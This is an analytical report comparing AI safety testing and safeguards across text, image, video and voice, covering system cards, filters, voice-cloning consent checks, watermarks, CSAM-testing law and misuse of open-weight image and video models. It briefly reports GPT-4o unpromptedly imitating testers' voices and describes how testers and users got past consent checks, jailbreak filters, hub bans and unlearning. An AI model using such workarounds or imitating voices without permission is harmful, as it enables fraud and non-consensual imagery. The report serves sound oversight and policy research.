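System cards describe tests that developers ran on their own products, so they reflect the companies' effort more closely than academic benchmarks do. Counting pages for each modality is the simplest way to measure that effort, but counting tests is better because a long section may just contain more charts. The count should include every separate test in all the cards a developer published in a given period, grouped by the type of output each test evaluates.

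It is important to include all the cards because a developer may describe each modality in a different document. OpenAI did this for text and speech, images, and video:

| OpenAI document | Output | Examples of what OpenAI tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o system card (August 2024) | Text and speech | Help with biological threats and hacking; imitating a voice without permission; erotic and violent speech |
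| Addendum on GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Image | Child safety; pictures of public figures |
| Sora 2 system card (September 2025) | Video with sound | Sexual content with and without a real person's likeness; violence; extremism |

Together, the three documents show that OpenAI tested every modality, but for different risks. The first document alone describes no work on fake images. The text tests included help with weapons and hacking, while the image and video tests focused more on sexual content and the use of real people's likenesses. In the speech tests, GPT-4o in rare cases answered testers in an imitation of their own voices, which a transcript would not reveal. OpenAI therefore limited it to preset voices and added a program to stop any others.

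OpenAI also converted existing text tests to speech to see whether GPT-4o would refuse the same requests when they were spoken. This is a sensible check, but counting every converted test as new work on voice would overstate how much safety work voice gets.

The system cards differ more in detail than in the number of topics they cover. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, has dozens of pages, while the one for Sora 2 has only a few. Much of the difference comes from tests for dangerous knowledge, hacking and deception by the model, which have little to do with everyday fraud or abuse. These documents predate the 2026 models, so they are evidence of the pattern only up to late 2025.

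Comparing companies is harder because they sell different products. Anthropic's Claude models write text and code but don't generate photographs or speech, so nearly all the tests in their system cards evaluate text or actions taken through software. Counting the tests in system cards across the industry would therefore partly measure how many companies sell chatbots. The fairest comparison is within a company that offers all the modalities.

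### Safety frameworks

To use safety frameworks as a proxy, a researcher can list the dangers they name and check which modality each one mainly involves. The frameworks that three leading developers had in 2025 give a lopsided result:

| Framework | Main dangers named |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research |
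| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The same four kinds of weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI that does AI research; AI that resists human control |

None of the three frameworks lists cloned voices or fake sexual images as a separate danger. Developers test for the dangers that are listed mostly with written questions, programming tasks and software agents, so this work goes mainly to text models. The listed dangers aren't formally tied to a modality, though, and a model could manipulate people through speech or video. OpenAI's framework also covered persuasion until April 2025, when the company removed that category and said it would deal with the risk through other rules, such as its usage policies.

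This count underestimates the safety effort for images and voice, putting it near zero when the system cards show otherwise. The frameworks cover rare, extremely severe harm, while companies handle fake nudes and impersonation through usage policies, filters and account bans. The count is better evidence of what companies prioritize than of how much work they do. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon triggers a formal process that can delay its release, but the frameworks set no comparable threshold for a model that makes convincing nudes of real people.

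## Comparing the safeguards on hosted text, image, video and voice services

Counts of safety tests show what researchers have examined, but not what stops a harmful request on a service people use. A hosted provider can intervene before the model runs, while it generates a response, before the output reaches the user, and later, when someone reviews the account. Services differ greatly in at how many of these stages they intervene. Requests to write scam text, undress a person in a photo, and clone a voice from someone else's recording illustrate these differences.

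### A request for scam text

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email that warns bank customers about a problem with their accounts and tells them to log in through a link. The first obstacle is refusal training. Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that most models have had this training.

The provider can also run input and output filters, known as classifiers. These are often AI models themselves, but the provider can update them without retraining the chatbot.

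How much protection each layer adds depends on whether the layers miss the same requests. Suppose refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 20% of scam requests. If their misses were unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the requests would get past all three. If they all missed the same requests, 20% would. The real figure is probably in between, since a request that reads like ordinary office work may pass every layer that checks only the text.

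Account monitoring can detect misuse that isn't visible in a single request. One notice about a bank account looks harmless, but a new user requesting 500 versions for customers of a dozen banks looks suspicious. Threat reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show that the large text providers monitor accounts this way. But they usually ban a user only after the user has received some of the output.

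Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for text filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers sent Claude 10,000 prompts designed to get past its refusals. Claude alone answered 86% of them, but only 4.4% succeeded once classifiers checked the requests and replies. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computing power needed by about 24%. The work mainly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore shows what a text filter can do when a company invests in it, but not how well companies filter scams.

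The evidence on scams consists mostly of examples. In the Reuters investigation, Grok wrote a phishing email and only added a warning. *Scamplified* (Winters, 2025), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, gives examples of how easily people can use chatbots and other AI products for scams. These examples show that some scam text gets through, but not how often the safeguards fail. Overall, Rescorla judges that guardrails on hosted models are "modestly effective" and that attackers and defenders are in an arms race.

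A filter can often judge harmful text from the words alone. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous whoever asks for them. A fake bank email is harder to judge, because real banks also write to customers about problems with their accounts, sometimes in the same words. The email is fraudulent because of who sends it and where the link goes. Rescorla makes a similar point about requests for disinformation, which often look innocent because the harm lies in presenting the result as true. Still, many scams contain combinations that a filter can look for, such as a tax office asking for payment in gift cards.

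### A request to undress someone in a photo

When a user uploads a photo of a woman and asks an image service to remove her clothes, the request itself is a strong sign of misuse, and the provider can check it more than once. According to OpenAI's March 2025 document on image generation in GPT-4o, the chat model can decline to pass the request to the image generator. If the model passes it on, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded picture, and other checks screen the finished image before the user sees it.

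That last check doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. Programs that detect nudity already exist, and Rescorla thinks hosted providers can probably prevent most explicit images, though not all. A provider that refuses all nudity doesn't have to establish whether the woman agreed, but it also turns away artists and adults who want explicit pictures of themselves.

A provider that allows some explicit images has a much harder job. Rescorla finds no general way to tell from an image whether its subject has consented. A filter could in principle recognize younger children, but distinguishing people just under 18 from people just over it is also difficult. So the difficulty of filtering depends partly on a business decision about adult content. xAI could have broadly banned nudity, so the mass misuse of Grok's image editor before xAI tightened it isn't evidence that filtering was technically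 impossible.

Some services also block images of well-known people. This is feasible because the provider can list those people in advance and look for their names and faces. It helps politicians and actresses, but not the classmate in a nudify case, because the provider has no reason to list a private person.

Video services can use the same checks, but the checks have to cover many frames and often a soundtrack. The services can also ask people for consent to use their likeness. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it blocked videos of real people unless those people had recorded themselves and given permission. In the company's own tests, its safeguards stopped about 96% of attempts to produce sexual content that didn't use a real person's likeness and about 98% of attempts that did.

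Outside testers have reported worse results for other systems. Jiang and colleagues ran eight existing filters on the harmful requests in their video benchmark, and the filters caught between 10% and 72% of them. This doesn't show that OpenAI's filters are better, because the two tests used different requests and the outside test was designed to be difficult. To put a company's own pass rate in context, different filters need to be tested on the same requests. Neither result can be used to calculate how often real users succeed in getting harmful content.

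### Why a filter can't see consent

A filter can use only the information it receives, so it cannot determine from an ordinary recording whether the uploader has the speaker's permission.

Take 1,000 requests to clone a voice and suppose, to invent a figure, that 950 users have permission and 50 don't. If the requests look alike in every other way, the filter has these choices:

| Requests blocked | Abusive clones stopped | Legitimate users turned away |
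|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
| A random half | About 25 of 50 | About 475 of 950 |
| All | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 |

The filter turns away 19 legitimate users for every abuser it stops, however many requests it blocks. A larger model or more training data wouldn't improve that ratio, because the recording doesn't contain the missing fact. Real requests aren't completely alike. An instruction to undress someone, or a script in which a grandchild begs for bail money, is better evidence of abuse than the photo or voice sample. But a careful abuser may give no such clue when uploading.

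A provider can avoid the problem by refusing the whole category, as many image services do with nudity. A general chatbot company can do the same with voice cloning, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-4o to preset voices, but a voice-cloning company can't refuse to provide its main product. It can keep a list of protected voices, which again mainly helps famous people, or ask for evidence that the speaker agreed. Consent checks are therefore the main protection for an ordinary person's voice, and they have failed most of the published tests.

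### A recording of someone else's voice

Voice-cloning services need only a short recording. Speechify, for example, builds a model of a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds, and the model can then read aloud any text the user types. A parent's voicemail greeting or a teenager's public video would be long enough.

In March 2025, the American consumer group Consumer Reports examined six of these services. In Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, it concluded that four took no basic steps to stop unauthorized cloning. An NBC News story, republished by NBC Miami, gives the results by company:

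| Service | What the user had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed | No check of whether this was true |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice in real time | Testers easily got past the requirement |
| Descript | Record a specific statement of consent | Somewhat effective, since the statement was difficult to fake |

NBC counted five voice-cloning services with weak safeguards, while Consumer Reports counted four. The difference is that NBC included Resemble AI, which had a technical barrier that could be bypassed. Only one of the six services made it reasonably difficult to clone a stranger's voice.

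Most of the companies also did little to find out who their customers were, according to a senator's summary of the investigation, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. This weakens consent checks, and it also weakens account bans, because a provider that doesn't know whom it has banned will struggle to keep that person out.

The test was small, and it measured how hard the services were to misuse rather than how often people misused them. But an earlier test had a similar result. For *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, the news outlet Proof News examined eight voice-cloning services in 2024 and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent. ElevenLabs required a "voice CAPTCHA", a check on the speaker's voice, in its $99-a-month professional version but not in the $5 version that the reporters tested.

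*Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech service that still protects cheap and expensive clones differently. For a professional clone, the speaker has to read a text live, and the service checks that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker has agreed. The developers acknowledge that this statement is the only safeguard against misuse of instant clones, and that they have no specific policy for public figures beyond requiring consent.

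The live reading addresses the problem in the table of invented requests because it shows that the speaker was present and cooperated, which the uploaded file does not. Requiring it only for professional clones leaves a gap if an instant clone is convincing enough for a short phone call, in which the victim hears only a few frightened sentences.

HeyGen, which makes talking videos, has a stricter rule. According to *HeyGen Voice* (2026), the platform requires verified consent from the person whose voice it clones and lets that person have the voice removed at any time. Automated systems and human moderators check what users upload and generate. This is the company's own description, and the rule could still fail when tested, as Resemble AI's did.

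### Newer evidence on voice services

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED about scams. She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at unauthorized cloning it had detected, and how many of these it had caught before the service produced a voice and how many only afterwards. She also asked about the company's "no-go voices", a list of public figures whose voices it tries to stop users from cloning, and what share of attempts its system blocks.

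These figures would be more useful than another list of policies. If a company detected 1,000 attempts to clone a voice without permission and stopped 900 before producing the voice, its safeguards would have prevented 90% of the cases it detected. That percentage would omit every clone the company never noticed, so measuring those would still require an outside test with known numbers of permitted and unpermitted voices.

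In 2024, after somebody used ElevenLabs' technology to imitate President Biden before the New Hampshire primary, Michigan Public (2024) reported the company's claim that it blocked the voices of public figures at high risk of misuse. Responding to Hassan's letter, a spokesperson described the same kind of block and said that automated and human reviews look for violations, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). The other three companies didn't immediately answer Axios. ElevenLabs therefore has safeguards beyond its checkbox, but most of them protect famous people or take effect after a voice has been cloned.

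The most recent detailed test covers only Speechify. It appears in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for regulators and the advocacy group published in July 2026. The testers used free and paid accounts, for which Speechify asked only for an email address, and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. They report that neither the consent box nor a step in which users read a script aloud verified that the person whose voice was cloned had agreed.

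They then gave the service the texts of known scams, including:

- a demand for an unpaid parcel fee
- a boss who urgently needs gift cards
- a tax official threatening criminal charges
- a grandchild who needs bail money after a car accident

Speechify produced all of them and also reproduced the message from the 2024 fake Biden robocall in a clone of Biden's voice. The Consumer Federation of America adds that Speechify's terms prohibit deceptive clones, but its privacy policy states that employees don't monitor user content.

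These allegations come from a group that wants regulators to act, so it had reason to choose embarrassing examples. They also concern only one company, so they can't establish what is normal. Even so, they weaken an excuse the industry might otherwise have, that consent is difficult to verify from a recording. A service that turns typed text into speech receives the words before it makes any sound, so it could run the same kind of text filter as a chatbot. The filter would affect some legitimate users, since a film script may contain a kidnapper's call, but the difficulty of verifying consent can't explain having no filter at all.

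Live voice conversion, which changes a caller's voice into another one during a call, is harder to safeguard. The Joint Economic Committee letter cites security researchers who consider it important for phone scams. The provider has no finished script to check in advance and would have to judge the words as the caller speaks them, so confirming consent before the call matters even more.

Research reviews can miss voice because speech has its own research field. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence for safeguards on generators of text, images, music, video, human motion and 3D objects. It leaves out speech as a neighboring task with its own evaluation methods. That is a sensible limit for a survey, but readers using it to compare safeguards would learn nothing about cloned voices.

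### Marks that identify the output

If a provider fails to stop a request, it can make the result easier to recognize as AI-generated. A hidden watermark is a signal within the image, sound or text that people don't normally notice. Google's image generator Nano Banana adds a hidden watermark, SynthID, and users can ask Google whether a picture contains it. Provenance data is a record of a file's origin that is attached to the file, usually in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A digital signature ties the record to the file so that others can detect changes. OpenAI launched Sora 2 with both a visible watermark and a C2PA record.

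Rescorla considers both watermarks and C2PA records incomplete. People have found ways to remove watermarks, and there are theoretical reasons to think that no watermark can be permanent. C2PA records often disappear when messaging apps and social networks process a file, and web browsers don't display them. Most genuine photos have no record either, so a missing record is little help in judging whether a picture is real.

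The value of a mark also depends on the harm. A short phishing email has few words to carry a text watermark, which consists of slight patterns in word choice. A mark on a fake nude can help a social network find it or the police trace it, but the picture humiliates the woman even if everyone knows it is fake. A mark can be more useful on a fake political video, because the harm depends on people believing the video.

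Marks are least useful to someone who receives a phone call. A call transmits the sound but not the file, so a C2PA record would never reach the listener. A watermark in the sound might survive, but the phone would need software to detect it. *Alania-2* labels its responses as AI-generated but doesn't yet watermark the audio. For phone fraud, Rescorla is more hopeful about phone networks, which can verify the calling number and warn people about unverified calls.

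### The test that the law forbids

A tester can ask a chatbot for a phishing email and delete the result, or try to clone a consenting colleague's voice with a voice service, without doing any harm if the safeguard fails. But in many countries, a tester who asks an image model for CSAM commits a crime if the model produces it.

Developers can test parts of the system separately. They can send forbidden requests to the input filter with the image generator off, so no image is made, or check whether the model produces adult nudity. These tests can show whether the filter recognizes a forbidden request, but not what the model would produce if the filter missed it. A government memorandum from the UK Parliament argued that, without tests, developers can't tell when safeguards fail or verify that a fix works.

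In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defense for people who test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images. A minister told Parliament that testers could face prosecution for creating illegal images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government's amendment to the bill gave ministers the power to create the defense by regulation and to decide who may test, under strict conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. They could examine a model before its release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

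The proposal covers tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM, according to *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter from the Home Office minister responsible (Hanson, 2025). That matters for adult victims, because someone testing whether a service will undress real people faces a similar problem to someone testing for CSAM.

The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* reports. The Act also introduces an offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool built to create child abuse images. The testing defense needs regulations that name the authorized people and set the conditions, so the Act alone doesn't let every researcher start testing. It also permits developers to test but doesn't require them to.

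Published tests are scarce for one of the most serious harms that image models cause, partly because running the tests could be a crime. Their scarcity therefore isn't good evidence that developers care less about images than about text, but it does leave outsiders with little basis for trusting the safeguards.

### How widely services use each safeguard

The table rates how common each layer is among hosted services, not how well it works. "Widely" means that most large providers appear to use it, "some" means that at least one does but the practice isn't widespread, and "rare" means that its use is exceptional. "Unclear" means that there isn't enough evidence for a rating. A checkbox doesn't count as a consent check, because it verifies nothing. The entries for video and voice often depend on what one or two companies say about themselves, so they are less certain than those for text.

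| Safeguard | Text | Image | Video | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Widely: Rescorla | Some: Rescorla | Unclear | Some: OpenAI's GPT-4o system card |
| Input and output filters | Widely: Rescorla | Some: Rescorla | Some: OpenAI's Sora 2 system card | Some: *HeyGen Voice* |
| Blocks on public figures | Doesn't apply | Some: Rescorla | Some: OpenAI's Sora 2 system card | Some: Axios |
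| Consent checks | Doesn't apply | Rare: Rescorla | Some: OpenAI's Sora 2 system card | Some: NBC Miami |
| Watermarks or provenance data | Unclear | Some: Rescorla | Some: OpenAI's Sora 2 system card | Unclear |
| Account monitoring | Widely: threat reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Some: NCMEC's breakdown of reports | Unclear | Some: Axios |

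## Safeguards on open-weight models and the sites that distribute them

Input filters, consent checks and account bans run on a provider's computers, so they don't apply to someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. For open-weight models, the remaining chances to intervene are when a developer trains the model, when a hub distributes it, and when a business builds a service on it. Most of the evidence concerns sexual images and video.

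### From the developer to the victim

Kamachee and colleagues trace the route from an open image or video model to its victims. A developer publishes the weights on a hub. Other people download them, train the model further on pornography or on photos of a particular woman, and upload the result, which others may adapt again. App makers run these adapted models behind a website with an upload button, so their customers need no technical skill. More skilled users can skip the app and run the model at home. The output spreads through social networks, forums and group chats.

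Most people who adapt an image model share only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that changes what the base model produces without altering its weights. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found model pages and tutorials suggesting that someone can make a LoRA of a particular person from as few as 20 photos in about 15 minutes on a high-end home graphics card.

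Different people could intervene at each link:

| Link in the chain | Who could intervene | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stability AI, Alibaba and other developers | Filter the training data, make the model harder to alter, test altered versions before release |
| Hub | Civitai, Hugging Face | Remove models built for abuse, ban the people who upload them |
| People who adapt models | Hubs, payment firms, police | Close accounts, cut off income, prosecute |
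| Apps and other services built on open models | The services themselves, app stores, payment firms | Filter requests and results, remove the app, refuse payments |
| Places where the images spread | Social networks, messaging services | Take the images down |

App stores have some leverage over apps that make sexualized deepfakes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over such images. But many nudify services are ordinary websites, which app stores don't control. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the research firm Graphika counted over 24 million visitors to 34 of these services in September 2023. The models come from a much smaller number of developers and hubs, which Kamachee and colleagues therefore regard as the bottlenecks.

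### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Comparing DALL-E 2 with the first Stable Diffusion can't show the effect of any single safeguard, because OpenAI both kept its model on its own computers and filtered the training data. Stability AI tested its model with early users but reported no tests for sexual images of real people.

Comparing Stability AI's own models is more useful. The company trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on web data that included pornography and some CSAM. In November 2022 it released version 2.0, whose training data it had filtered to remove adult material. Users complained, and one wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't generate sexual content. Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023 without saying how it had handled adult material in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used SDXL that the company had started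 including such material again.

They counted the adapted versions of each generation on Civitai. Dividing the number of sexual versions by the ratio they report also gives the approximate number of ordinary ones:

| Generation | Sexual versions | Ordinary versions (implied) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 75,700 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered data) | 186 | 930 | 0.20 |
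| SDXL | 19,015 | 27,600 | 0.69 |

The number of sexual versions fell about 200-fold from the first generation of Stable Diffusion to the second, but the number of ordinary versions also fell, by about 80-fold. People mostly gave up on Stable Diffusion 2.x for every purpose. The ratio of sexual to ordinary versions, which accounts for this overall decline, fell by a little more than half.

That smaller figure may understate the effect of filtering, since some people who also made ordinary images probably left because of the filter. Others left because version 2.0 was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The effect is therefore probably between a halving and a 200-fold drop. Even a halving would be a real effect for a safeguard that users can't simply switch off.

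### Which video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues published their study of video models in December 2025 and have since revised it. They chose the ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They searched more than 50 websites, chat servers and messaging groups for places where they could count search results. They used three ordinary and three sexual Reddit forums, Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models. They calculated each model name's share of the results for all the families, separately for ordinary and sexual content.

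The table gives the share of ordinary content first and the share of sexual content second:

| Model family | Model hits on Reddit | Models on Civitai and its archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16%, 40% | 41%, 62% | 91%, 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24%, 46% | 9%, 8% | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 9%, 6% | 24%, 16% | 3%, 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11%, 0.5% | 3%, 6% | 6%, 1% |

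Alibaba's Wan 2.x is the only model family that had a larger share of sexual content than of ordinary content in all three places. The evidence on the other three families in the table is mixed, although Kamachee and colleagues describe all four as disproportionately popular for sexual content. For example, LTX-Video's share of sexual models on Civitai was over twice its share of ordinary ones, but it had almost none of the sexual hits on Reddit.

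Wan's overall popularity explains most of its 94% share of the sexual videos, since it also accounted for 91% of the ordinary ones. The column also covers only four families and has no data for Stable Video Diffusion, which led on the sexual subreddits. The Reddit and Civitai results are better evidence that people choose Wan for sexual content in particular. Its sexual share was 2.5 times its ordinary share on Reddit and 1.5 times among Civitai's models.

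None of these figures measures abuse. Searching for non-consensual videos would have been legally and ethically risky, so Kamachee and colleagues assumed that people use the same models for NCII as for sexual content in general. They acknowledge that this assumption would be weaker if a model were popular for cartoon pornography, but they saw no sign of that among the ten.

Hawkins and colleagues' data on image models give other reasons for doubt. They classified thousands of versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs. About equal shares were openly sexual (4% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 5% of the Flux versions), so by that measure the two were about equally prone to abuse. But 29% of the Flux versions were made to depict a real person, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions. The comparison is an imperfect test, because most of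 the models of real people weren't openly sexual and their creators may have hidden a sexual purpose.

In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues also applied their Reddit method to Grok's video generator, a hosted service, and found that its share of sexual content was only 0.58 times its share of ordinary content. A month later, the mass misuse of Grok's image editor began, and at its peak users made as many as 7,751 sexualized images in an hour. The two tools are different, but nobody could have foreseen this misuse from the low ratio. The study is good evidence of which open models people use for pornography, but weaker evidence of their use for abuse.

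Kamachee and colleagues also examined what the ten developers had published about preventing NCII, and wrote to all of them. This gives a rough measure of safety effort on open video models:

| Measure | Developers that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from training data | 2 of 10 |
| Training the finished model to resist sexual use | 0 of 10 |
| Testing whether the model makes sexual content | 2 of 10 |
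| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Prohibiting NCII in the license | 5 of 10 |

The most common safeguard is one that developers can't enforce once a model has been downloaded. Alibaba described its filtering of Wan's training data in one sentence, and Wan's later popularity for sexual content suggests the filtering was weak. The researchers read reports in English, so they may have missed work described only in Chinese, and some developers may have done work they never described. Only one of the ten developers replied to the researchers, with a brief email.

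### Downloadable models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues searched for models of real people using what uploaders had written, without generating any images. By the end of 2024, uploaders to Civitai had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity", and people had downloaded these models 14.9 million times. The first appeared in November 2022, and uploaders added nearly 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

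Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. Based on the names and descriptions, they found about 2,080 that were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those people were women.

Download counts don't measure how many fake nudes were made, because one model can make thousands of pictures or none. Only 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2% were tagged "nude". Those shares probably understate how often people used the models for sexual pictures, since Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages and uploaders had reason to avoid such tags. The ban left a large loophole because it covered only the example pictures on the site, not what a model could produce at home.

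The count also misses most victims like the classmate in the earlier example, because a boy who trains a LoRA on her photos has no reason to publish it. Hubs can do a lot to protect actresses and influencers from ready-made models, but they protect private people only indirectly, by limiting the supply of sexual models that someone could combine with a private LoRA.

### Harmful image models across eight hubs

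In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) give the broadest count of image models whose creators advertise them for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. They listed such purposes from the rules of seven hubs, searched eight hubs for 99 related keywords, and had GPT-5 classify the models they found by their descriptions. GPT-5 labeled 23,947 of 28,948 text-to-image models as harmful. Two people checked a sample of 500 and found that about 12% of GPT-5's labels were wrong and that it had missed about 6% of the labels that applied.

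The total is much larger than the number of distinct models made for abusing people. Wang and colleagues counted each version and copy separately, and 9,760 of the entries are copies from another hub. Their definition also includes copyright infringement (38% of entries) and sexual content of any kind (76%). Only 935 entries advertise the likeness of a real person, and 1,105 involve minors in sexual contexts, a label that doesn't separate drawings from realistic images.

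The count of 935 is surprisingly low next to the 34,439 "Celebrity" models. Civitai's later ban on models of real people may explain part of the difference. But Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with one tag, while Wang and colleagues found only models that matched their keywords, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure the ban's effect.

Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the models and had another AI model score the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the adapted models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the base models. The base models could already produce much of the harmful content, which is another reason to focus on how developers train them.

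Some companies also offer open models as hosted services. Runware, which runs image models for other businesses, offered 3,928 of the models in the collection through its programming interface. A company that hosts models can check prompts and results, just as OpenAI can. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in the collection (as opposed to LoRAs) included a standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

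### What happens when a hub removes models

Civitai introduced stricter content rules on April 23, 2025. In May, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to recreate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that the technology news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography.

Users then worked together to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face, whose rules also prohibited them. Hugging Face left some up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. If Civitai had hosted about 34,000 models of real people, users saved roughly 15% of them. Access probably fell by much less than 85%, since people may have saved the most popular models first and other copies exist.

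Wang and colleagues found that CivArchive, a site with no published content rules, added a large batch of Civitai's harmful models on April 24, the day after the first rule change. This looks more like bulk copying than the migration they describe, because every harmful model they found on CivArchive was a copy, and Civitai gained almost as many new harmful models in May (446) as in April (451).

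Models removed from one hub can remain available elsewhere. Civitai had removed 997 (12%) of the 8,318 harmful models on CivArchive, but people could still get them through the archive. These figures don't show how often removal fails, because that would require knowing how many harmful models Civitai has removed in total, including those no longer available anywhere.

The archive mainly collects links to files hosted elsewhere, and the files for 2,099 of its harmful models are on Hugging Face. Just 424 accounts had uploaded the ones that Wang and colleagues traced, so Hugging Face could cut off many of these copies by acting against a few hundred users. Finding the files is harder, because Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports and four-fifths of the collections that hold them have no description. Wang and colleagues suggest that model-hosting sites share hashes of the models they remove,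 as companies already do with known abuse images. This would catch exact copies, but even a slight change to a file gives it a new hash.

Proactive checks can also stop a model before it spreads. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for making CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. Civitai's count excludes any attempts it failed to notice.

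Many people who adapt models take payments, so payment companies can put pressure on them. Wang and colleagues found 1,393 links from model pages to outside sites, and 43% led to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where creators sell images, premium models and training services. One group behind 668 of the model entries advertised 914 completed commissions, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters. Cutting off payments could shrink this business considerably, but it wouldn't affect the volunteers who moved models to Hugging Face.

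### Making a model harder to alter

After training, a developer can try to remove a model's ability to make sexual images, a process called unlearning. Kamachee and colleagues report that with most methods, clever prompts or a little more training can bring the ability back. One 2025 method held up for as many as 2,500 steps of training on sexual images, while the model could still learn harmless subjects. This laboratory result is promising, but a patient user can train for more steps than the researchers tested.

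Developers could test such methods before release by attempting the harmful training themselves. None of the ten video developers reported doing this. Because most misuse comes from altered versions, testing only the original model makes little sense.

A fake nude requires a model that can draw nudity and reproduce a particular face. Filtering and unlearning address the nudity but do little about the face, because a user can teach the model a new face with a few ordinary photos. A developer can't block that training without also stopping people from making pictures of themselves.

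### Laws aimed at the models

Most deepfake laws apply to the images or the people who share them. The offense in the UK's Crime and Policing Act applies to tools built to create child abuse images, so police could act against someone who trains or shares a LoRA for that purpose without first finding a victim or an image. The offense is less likely to apply to the developer of a general image model, even one often misused, because the developer built it for other purposes. The offense is too new to judge by its results.

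An Arkansas law from April 2025 targets developers instead. It lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. It is unclear which safeguards count as reasonable for a model that anyone can alter. Filtering the training data seems the easiest requirement to defend, since at least one developer has already done it with some effect.

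### Determined users and casual ones

Anyone determined enough can get around all of these measures, and a single unfiltered copy can supply everyone else. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that most people aren't that determined, and that many of those who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite online piracy, where removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though people could still find pirated copies with some effort.

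That comparison supports a modest effect at best. Someone who gives up on a pirated film can buy it, but a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute and may keep looking. He also probably uses an app, so making models harder to adapt mainly inconveniences the app makers, who have the skill and financial incentive to get around the obstacle. Obstacles should work best where unskilled users encounter them directly, in search results, app stores and payment pages.

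How much a developer's safeguards hinder misuse depends on what other models are available. When Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1.x. Using an older model is a real disadvantage only while newer models are much better. Video models are improving quickly, so filtering the next generation could still deny abusers a large gain in realism. For still images, much of that opportunity has passed. Nobody has measured how many people give up on making a fake nude when one tool stops working and how many switch to another.

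### How text differs

An old image model is good enough for an abuser who wants a fake nude. Some misuse of text models, especially hacking, depends much more on the newest abilities, which are usually available first through hosted services. If open models trail by several months, safeguards on hosted services give defenders that much time to prepare.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a public hosted model first matched it. The research group Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own index from January to May 2026. Two other estimates cover only hacking ability: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How far behind are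 open models?* compares results on public tests with those on tests whose questions are secret.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
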